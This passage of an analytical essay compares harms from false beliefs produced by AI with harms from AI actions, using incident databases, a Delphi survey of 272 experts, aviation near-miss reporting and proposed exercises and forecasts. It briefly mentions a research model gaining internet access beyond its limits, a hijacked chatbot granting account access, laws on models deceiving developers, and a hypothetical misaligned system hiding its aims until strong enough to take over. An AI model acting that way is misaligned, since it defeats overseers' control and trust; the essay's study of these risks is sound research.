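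Part of the change in recorded incidents is probably real. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by weak or unreliable systems fell. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. TIME reported that misinformation cases fell in 2025, while cases involving people's relationships with chatbots, including delusions, increased. Deception by people using AI therefore seems to be replacing model error as the main recorded source of false belief.

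The total number of recorded incidents is rising too. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in July 2026. But incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, so some of the growth may come from journalists writing more about AI.

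*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions of an incident differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as incidents, while the OECD records potential harms separately as hazards. The halted boarding of the Chinese ship could therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard in the OECD's records.

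*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database with some false entries probably gives a reasonable minimum count for most kinds of harm. That may be true of each pathway's total, but comparing the totals is still unreliable because the unreported cases might come mostly from one pathway.

### One editor's quarter

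One batch of incidents shows how much a count can depend on who collects them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 under ten headings. Three headings, with 71 incidents in total, mostly involve false beliefs: scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), and invented sources or other errors in formal records (19). Two others, with 29 incidents in total, suggest AI actions: robots and vehicles (18), and agents and cybersecurity (11).

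Fifteen of the 148 incidents come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After noticing fakes about its election, Atherton searched back through the local press for more. Without Kosovo, the count is 56 to 29 instead of 71 to 29. Atherton warns that the groups don't measure how often anything happens. A similar search in another small country could presumably have added 15 more fakes.

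Many of these entries also describe the material as "purportedly" AI-generated, and a fake video made without AI would fall outside the comparison. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer of the AI system in 1,706 of their 3,828 misuse incidents, so it must often be hard to check whether AI was used.

The headings don't match the pathways either, as the sorting test shows for six of the incidents.

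| Incident, as reported | Atherton's heading | Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to give them access to Instagram accounts | Agents and cybersecurity | Action: the hackers fooled a program, not a person |
| A Meta agent gave advice that exposed sensitive data to the wrong employees | Agents and cybersecurity | Belief, if an employee trusted bad advice |
| An AI-assisted security report led to the blocking of a company's web domains | Agents and cybersecurity | Belief, if the report was wrong |
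| Google's phone alerts underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, and millions of people got no urgent warning | Robots and vehicles | Belief, for anyone who relied on the alerts |
| A robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it away | Robots and vehicles | Action |
| A fake picture misled officials searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea | Privacy, identity and other fakes | Belief |

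The earthquake case is the most serious of these and the hardest to classify. A silent phone can mislead its owner only if the owner expects it to warn of danger. Many people in the region may not have known the alerts existed, in which case the silence gave them no false belief.

Companies' warnings to investors show a different gap. American law requires listed companies to disclose important risks, and Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with those companies' filings. The filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk, before or just after the event, for 67% of system failures, a group that included inaccurate output as well as malfunctions and security flaws. They did so for 0 of 65 incidents of damage to the information ecosystem and 2 of 64 involving disinformation and surveillance.

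A plausible reason is that a customer can sue over a faulty product, but no particular person can sue over the public being worse informed. The companies therefore warn about model error, which is one source of false belief, but not about false beliefs spread across a whole society.

### The large cases of autumn 2026

The databases cover little or none of autumn 2026, when several of the largest cases happened. Most of those cases belong mainly to the action pathway.

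The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the methods were old, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least a sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a firm figure for the share that do.

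The published totals don't separate three kinds of attack. If an agent finds an unpatched security flaw and copies the data, the harm belongs to the action pathway, because correcting people's beliefs would not have stopped it. If the agent first writes an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, the case is mixed. If AI only explains a technique to a criminal who then carries out the attack, the case fits neither pathway, like the garden poisoning.

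In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element.

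There is no public evidence that AI produced the sham interviews the thieves used to deceive people. The sorting test involves correcting only the false beliefs that AI output produced, so on what is known, this deception does not make the theft a mixed case. The theft belongs to the action pathway if the hijacked AI tool did something the thieves needed, and otherwise AI was incidental.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. The event belongs on the action side because the concern was what the model could do outside its limits, not what anybody might believe. It involved no theft and no damage was reported, so it is best treated as a near miss.

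These cases add only a few entries to a database, but they could reverse a ranking of the two pathways by money lost. One of the larger scams in Atherton's list cost a senior in Ontario nearly $1 million, and it would take about 6,300 such scams to match the Binance theft. Another case, a scam network, was linked to $75 million in proceeds, and it would take 84 networks of that size to match the theft. These comparisons show how much one large case can affect the totals, but they don't show that the action pathway cost more in 2026, because newspapers never cover most fraud victims.

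### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Past incidents provide little evidence about rare disasters, but experts can at least try to forecast them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and covered the 24 subdomains in MIT's repository.

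The experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own field. They did this first for a future with no new efforts against AI risks, then for one with "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
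| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

False information ranked fifth of the 24 risks on mean severity, only 0.05 points behind dangerous capabilities, even though the category covers only inadvertent falsehoods, such as a chatbot's wrong answer. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the list, 22.1% included disinformation, 21.6% included the loss of a shared reality, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

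The near-tie on severity and the wide gap on catastrophe seem to contradict each other, but they don't. Take two invented forecasts:

| Level of harm | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | 5% | 3% |
| 2, minor | 15% | 12% |
| 3, substantial | 30% | 35% |
| 4, severe | 30% | 37% |
| 5, catastrophic | 20% | 13% |
| Mean severity | 3.45 | 3.45 |

Forecast A has a much higher chance of catastrophe but also a higher chance of little harm, and the two cancel out in the mean. The mean treats each step up the scale as equal, even though level 3 means 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 means up to a million, and level 5 means more than a million. For anyone who cares mostly about lives lost, the chance of catastrophe is therefore a better measure than the mean, and it supports concentrating on dangerous capabilities.

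The experts expect mitigation to narrow the gap. It lowers their estimated chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, eight for misalignment, and between three and eight for false information. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall, so the larger drop is weak evidence that dangerous capabilities are easier to deal with. They also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

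### What counts as a catastrophe

The study defines a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. American regulators typically value preventing a death at about $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both give 20% even if one expects a very expensive failure and the other expects mass death.

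The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a pilot, because existing estimates put some current damage above that figure already. Even $100 billion is within reach of ordinary error if small losses add up, and nothing in the scale requires a single event. If a billion people each lost $20 a year through bad AI advice, they would reach the threshold in five years:

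$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \$20 \times 5 = \$100 \text{ billion}$$

The Binance theft, by contrast, would count only as severe.

Some harms to belief also count as catastrophic in themselves on the scale, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust in which people can't discern facts. An expert could therefore assign a high probability to catastrophe from false information without expecting any deaths. A definition based on deaths alone would probably widen the gap between false information and weapons, although the study can't show by how much.

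The names of the risks are also misleading. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" given to the experts includes deception, persuasion, manipulation and political strategy, not only the cyberattacks and weapons design that the name suggests. The definition of misalignment also mentions manipulation and deception. Some of the 21.5% therefore belongs to the belief pathway or to mixed cases. Weapons and cyberattacks are a better proxy for AI actions, although a person may do the damage with AI's help. Adding up the categories for each pathway wouldn't solve this, because the same disaster could appear in several of them.

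An average can also hide strong disagreement, and the experts in this study did disagree sharply about catastrophes. If nine experts gave a 3% chance and one was certain of catastrophe, their mean would be 12.7%, almost exactly the figure for false information. Each risk also had its own group of raters, who claimed expertise in it. Specialists in false information or weapons may worry more about their own subject than other people do.

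### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

Taken together, the experts' answers are startling. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation because the risks are probably linked and one disaster could count under several headings. Even so, the overall chance can't be lower than the largest single figure, so the average answers imply at least a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years.

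Forecasting tournaments, in which people make predictions and try to persuade one another, have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. However, one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as an event that kills about 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, so a $100 billion loss would not have counted.

An invented rule shows how much that difference could explain. Suppose every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely. Going from one million deaths to 800 million then makes it about 107 times less likely, and

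$$\frac{21.5\%}{107} \approx 0.2\%$$

which is within the tournaments' range. The two sets of forecasts could therefore be compatible. But if each tenfold increase only halved the chance, the result would be nearly 3%, and the experts would be far more pessimistic than the tournaments' forecasters.

The Delphi experts may be somewhat too pessimistic. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do (people with a proven record of accurate predictions), and many of the Delphi experts had volunteered to answer a survey about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reasonably chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires detailed knowledge, but as a result the ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than the percentages.

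Forecasters in earlier surveys mostly estimated the danger from AI as a whole, so better calibration alone would not settle the comparison. A forecaster who correctly put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% would still have to estimate how often it would begin with an AI system's action rather than with people's false beliefs.

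## What evidence would show which pathway is larger?

Incident counts and expert forecasts suggest different answers, and nobody designed either to compare the two pathways. Researchers could get better evidence by classifying incidents by a single rule, collecting near misses, testing how people act on false AI advice, and scoring forecasts about each pathway. Within a few years, this evidence could probably show which pathway does more everyday harm, but it would reveal much less about the rarest disasters.

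### What four quiet years rule out

In the four years since ChatGPT came out, nobody has identified a war that AI caused. To see how little this proves, suppose that such wars happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of seeing none in $n$ years is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. By the usual convention, the record rules out a rate only if that rate would have made such a quiet period less than 5% likely. The highest rate still allowed is therefore

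$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After four years, the limit is 0.75 wars a year. Nobody thinks the rate is that high, but that judgment is based on what people know about governments, not on the four years without a war. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, the figure in the earlier toy comparison, would take about 300,000 years without a war. The same limit applies to an AI takeover, so the absence of both disasters doesn't show which is more likely. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but AI systems have changed enormously since 2022.

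Counting near misses doesn't by itself lower the limit. Suppose ten false AI reports a year reach a military's last check before an attack, and over four years the check has caught all 40. By the same rule, up to 3/40 of such reports, or 7.5%, could still get through. At ten reports a year, that is up to 0.75 attacks a year, the same limit as before.

Near-miss reports show how often people get close to disaster, and exercises can provide separate evidence of how reliably the last check stops them. If officers caught all 300 false reports in realistic exercises, the upper limit on the share that slip through would fall to 1%, and the limit on attacks would fall to 0.1 a year.

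### Sorting incidents under one rule

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's several classification schemes to every entry. A project to compare the pathways could start with a random sample of 600 incidents. Three coders would independently use the sorting test to classify each incident as belief, action, mixed, neither or "can't tell". They would need the last option because press reports often don't reveal what the victims believed.

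*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) provides a model for sorting cases by pathway. Two raters first sorted about a fifth of 156 service outages with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then sorted the outages, and a second, independent sorting of 31 of them matched the first about 90% of the time. Raters sorting cases by pathway would probably agree less often, because working out from a newspaper what somebody believed is harder than finding the cause of an outage.

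Coders also agree partly by luck, so they should report a measure that corrects for this. The most common one is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases two coders agree on, and $P_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose they agree on 80% of incidents, and each classifies 60% as belief, 20% as action, 10% as mixed and 10% as neither. They would agree by chance on $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 42\%$ of incidents, so kappa is 0.66, which is good but far from perfect.

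High overall agreement between coders can hide disagreement about a single category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people who coded responses to AI incidents agreed well overall, but their agreement on one subcategory was only 0.17. The mixed category could easily have the same problem, so coders should publish an agreement figure for each pathway. They should calculate it before they discuss their answers, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) did with a random 150 of its 1,331 incidents.

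The coders should record deaths, injuries, financial losses and damage to institutions in separate columns, because a single severity score would hide how they had weighed them. They should also record later effects, which Chin says researchers often neglect. For instance, after a false flood forecast, residents may ignore the next accurate one. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 60 people, the coders should record one cause and 60 harms.

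Even perfect coding can't correct for incidents that nobody reported. Reporting to the two main public databases is voluntary and unrewarded, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out. Researchers need a sample in which everyone has a known chance of selection to draw valid conclusions about a whole population, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). The project should therefore add a survey of, say, 20,000 randomly chosen adults and 2,000 firms. Many respondents won't know that an AI answer misled them, so some could share the answers behind their recent medical or financial decisions for experts to check.

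### How aviation collects near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided an accident, and the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. In December, the pilots of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake on their way into Washington. They wrongly believed that the controller's clearance made it safe to descend, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

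The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the next year. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because people would be more willing to confess to an outsider than to the regulator that could punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes something that went wrong or nearly did.
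2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes all names, returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
4. If the danger remains, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

The incentives are as important as the procedure. Under the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes those reports on with the names included. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline.

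By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern. The error could have given someone a false belief during a flight.

The system is good at finding hazards but can't measure how common they are. Reports fell from about 108,000 in 2019 to 66,000 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded aircraft. Similarly, a rise in reported AI near misses might mean only that more people use AI or have heard of the reporting scheme.

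An AI version could take reports from intelligence analysts, doctors, traders, emergency dispatchers and engineers who run agents. They would fill in a form with what the AI system said or did, what people believed, which check stopped the harm and how many checks remained. An official who helped stop the boarding of the Chinese ship could have filled it in without naming the analyst. Reports from people are necessary because software misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

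### What AI companies have to report

Most current rules start from harm that has already happened.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Left out |
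| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Staged by severity | Defined, but the company judges whether to escalate them |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only the deception clause covers events without harm |
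| South Korea's financial guidelines (voluntary) | An AI incident that could spread through the financial system | "Immediately" | A concern that one may occur is enough |

Legal definitions of a reportable AI incident could bias a comparison of the pathways. California's definition, which New York has adopted, mostly describes AI systems that escape control or deceive their developers, so an accidental error in a flood forecast probably wouldn't qualify, even if people drowned. The EU rule covers indirect harm, including harm that occurs when an AI system misleads a doctor. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed its obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which may delay useful data.

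Incident reporting has larger gaps elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the US and China, found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions. Ten had no incident-reporting duty of their own, and none had a body that combines reports from different companies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that only about a quarter of 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

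Nuclear regulation has a better trigger for reporting. An operator must report any event that could have disabled the backup cooling, even if the plant didn't need it at the time, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The AI equivalent would be to require a report whenever an AI falsehood or an unauthorised AI action gets past every check but the last. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws two further lessons from aviation, that reporting should be separate from liability and that investigators should be independent. Otherwise, companies have good reason not to report.

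### Exercises with true and false advice

Most experiments on AI persuasion used members of the public, and the best-known war games had AI make the decisions. A better test would use people who make such decisions for a living and give the same AI system different roles.

Take a flood exercise in which emergency teams each handle 20 simulated storms. In two of the storms, the AI system has the wrong forecast. Organisers randomly assign each team to one of four groups:

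- **No AI.** The team works from river gauges and phone calls.
- **Adviser.** The AI system gives a forecast, and the team decides whether to evacuate and when to open the dam.
- **Agent.** The AI system operates the dam itself.
- **Agent with approval.** The AI system proposes opening the gates, and the team approves or refuses on the basis of its report.

The organisers then compare simulated deaths, the time each team took and how often each team checked another source. They use the adviser group to measure the belief pathway, the agent group to measure the action pathway, and the approval group to measure mixed cases. The AI system makes the same mistakes in every group, so any difference between the groups comes from the system's role.

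True advice has to be part of the test because AI also prevents mistakes. Suppose teams without AI decide wrongly in 12% of storms. With true AI advice they decide wrongly in 4%, and with false advice in 50%. If a share $e$ of the advice is false, the overall error rate is

$$0.04(1-e) + 0.5e = 0.04 + 0.46e$$

If 5% of the AI system's advice is false, the rate is 6.3%, about half the rate without AI. The system stops helping when more than about 17% of its advice is false.

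In a simulated market, some traders could receive a false AI report that a bank is failing. Organisers would measure how much these traders sell and whether their selling persuades others to sell. In another exercise, officials could receive intelligence about a suspicious ship and choose whether to board it, follow it or wait. Half of the groups would see labels on the findings that came from AI, to test whether disclosure makes officials more careful.

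The main practical limit is the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

teams. If false advice raises the share of teams that board the ship from 10% to 20%, that is about 200 teams per group. If it raises the share to 40%, about 30 are enough. A defence ministry might spare 60 teams but hardly 400, so an exercise would probably find a large effect and miss a small one.

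### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasting questions should come in pairs that differ only in the pathway. For example:

- **Belief.** Before January 1, 2030, will a single event kill at least 50 people because somebody relied on a falsehood that AI produced, without any AI action that the harm required?
- **Action.** Before January 1, 2030, will a single event kill at least 50 people because of what an AI system did, where correcting AI-produced false beliefs would not have prevented the deaths?

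A third question would cover mixed cases, and similar sets of questions could cover losses of $1 billion or the use of force against another country. Three judges, named in advance, would apply the sorting test to the findings of official inquiries, courts and independent investigations. They would also need to be able to answer "unknown", because if missing evidence counted as "no", a government could make AI look safer by refusing to investigate.

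The organisers could score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave a 10% chance gets 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and the forecaster with the lowest average score wins. This method works for fairly common events. If 100 unrelated events each have a 5% chance, the probability that none happens is 0.6%, compared with 37% if each has a 1% chance. But to rule out a chance of 0.1% per event, the organisers would need about 3,000 questions that all resolve "no".

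A forecasting tournament should therefore include smaller, more frequent harms, such as losses of $10 million. Forecasters who predict those well would deserve more trust on rare, larger harms, though skill at predicting fraud may not carry over to predicting war.

### What each view predicts

The views below aren't all exclusive, and the numerical thresholds are only suggestions. Each prediction runs to the end of 2029.

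| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief is the larger danger, including in the worst cases | Near misses involving military force come more often from AI falsehoods than from AI actions, and experienced officials often act on false reports in exercises | Officials catch nearly all false reports even under time pressure, and most of the gravest near misses come from AI actions |
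| AI action is the larger danger | As agents get more access to money and equipment, severe harm from their actions grows faster than severe harm from false belief | Agents get much more access, but severe harm from their actions stays flat while harm from false belief rises |
| False belief is more common, but AI action has the worse extremes | Belief cases lead in number, and action cases lead among the worst 1% | Belief cases also lead among the worst 1% |
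| The worst harms need both | At least half of severe incidents are mixed | Coders who agree well put fewer than a quarter under mixed |
| AI falsehoods mostly replace human ones | Teams with AI advice make no more serious mistakes than teams without it | Teams with AI advice make clearly more serious mistakes, even though most of the advice is true |

None of these results would be decisive. If someone thinks the second view is four times as likely as the first, and then sees a result that is three times as likely under the first, they should still favor the second view, but consider it only a third more likely than the first.

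Almost any result in the table is compatible with the view that takeover is the main danger. A misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so a few years without severe incidents would be weak evidence against that view. The position is coherent, but people who hold it need other evidence, such as tests of whether models hide their aims or behave differently when they appear to be unobserved.

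### Obstacles that better methods won't remove

Military secrecy hides some of the most important cases. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because unnamed people talked to reporters, and both international surveys of AI rules described above exclude military matters. A reporting office with security clearance could publish yearly totals, without details, of how many AI findings a military withdrew and how far each had got. Governments may refuse even this, since the totals would reveal weaknesses to their enemies. Secrecy probably also hides failures of autonomous weapons, so it isn't clear which pathway it leads the public to underestimate more.

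Researchers can't ethically tell a real town that a flood warning is false, or encourage a delusion in someone who is ill. They can ask professionals to agree in advance to an unannounced test sometime that year, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and explain it afterwards. But participants may be unusually careful because they expect a trick, or careless because they know nobody can really die, so the results could understate or overstate the harm.

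Shared causes make a large set of incidents less informative than it looks. Imagine 1,000 incidents in ten groups of 100, where each group involves the same model. If incidents within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 92$$

independent ones. The same fault can also feed both pathways, for instance when a model that misreads river data advises one town and runs the dam in another. Counting the results separately would then make one problem look like two, and repairing the model would reduce both kinds of harm at once.

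For the most extreme disasters, even perfect records and exercises leave out the final steps, such as those from a boarding to a nuclear war, so estimates of those steps will still depend on history and judgement.

### Disagreements about values

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that over ten years false beliefs from AI cause 1,000 deaths and leave a country unable to agree on who won an election, while AI actions cause 3,000 deaths. Anyone who considers the disputed election worse than the 2,000 additional deaths would judge the belief pathway larger, and incident data can't show whether that judgment is right.

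Every severity scale contains a judgement about how different kinds of harm compare. Saeri and colleagues used one that puts more than a million deaths on the same level as a global collapse of democracy or a permanent authoritarian regime. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with more than 100 million deaths. Moving that one entry could change the order of the risks without any new evidence about AI.

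People also differ over how much weight to give future generations, which matters a great deal if one pathway is more likely to do permanent damage. Some would rather prevent 100 certain deaths than a tiny chance of millions, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Some would subtract the lives that good AI advice saves from the harm of bad advice, while others think a company that misleads one patient can't make up for it by helping another.

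Researchers can make these choices visible by reporting deaths, financial losses and institutional damage separately, along with the point at which the ranking changes. In the election example that point is 2,000 deaths, and readers can decide whether they value the institutional damage at more or less than that.
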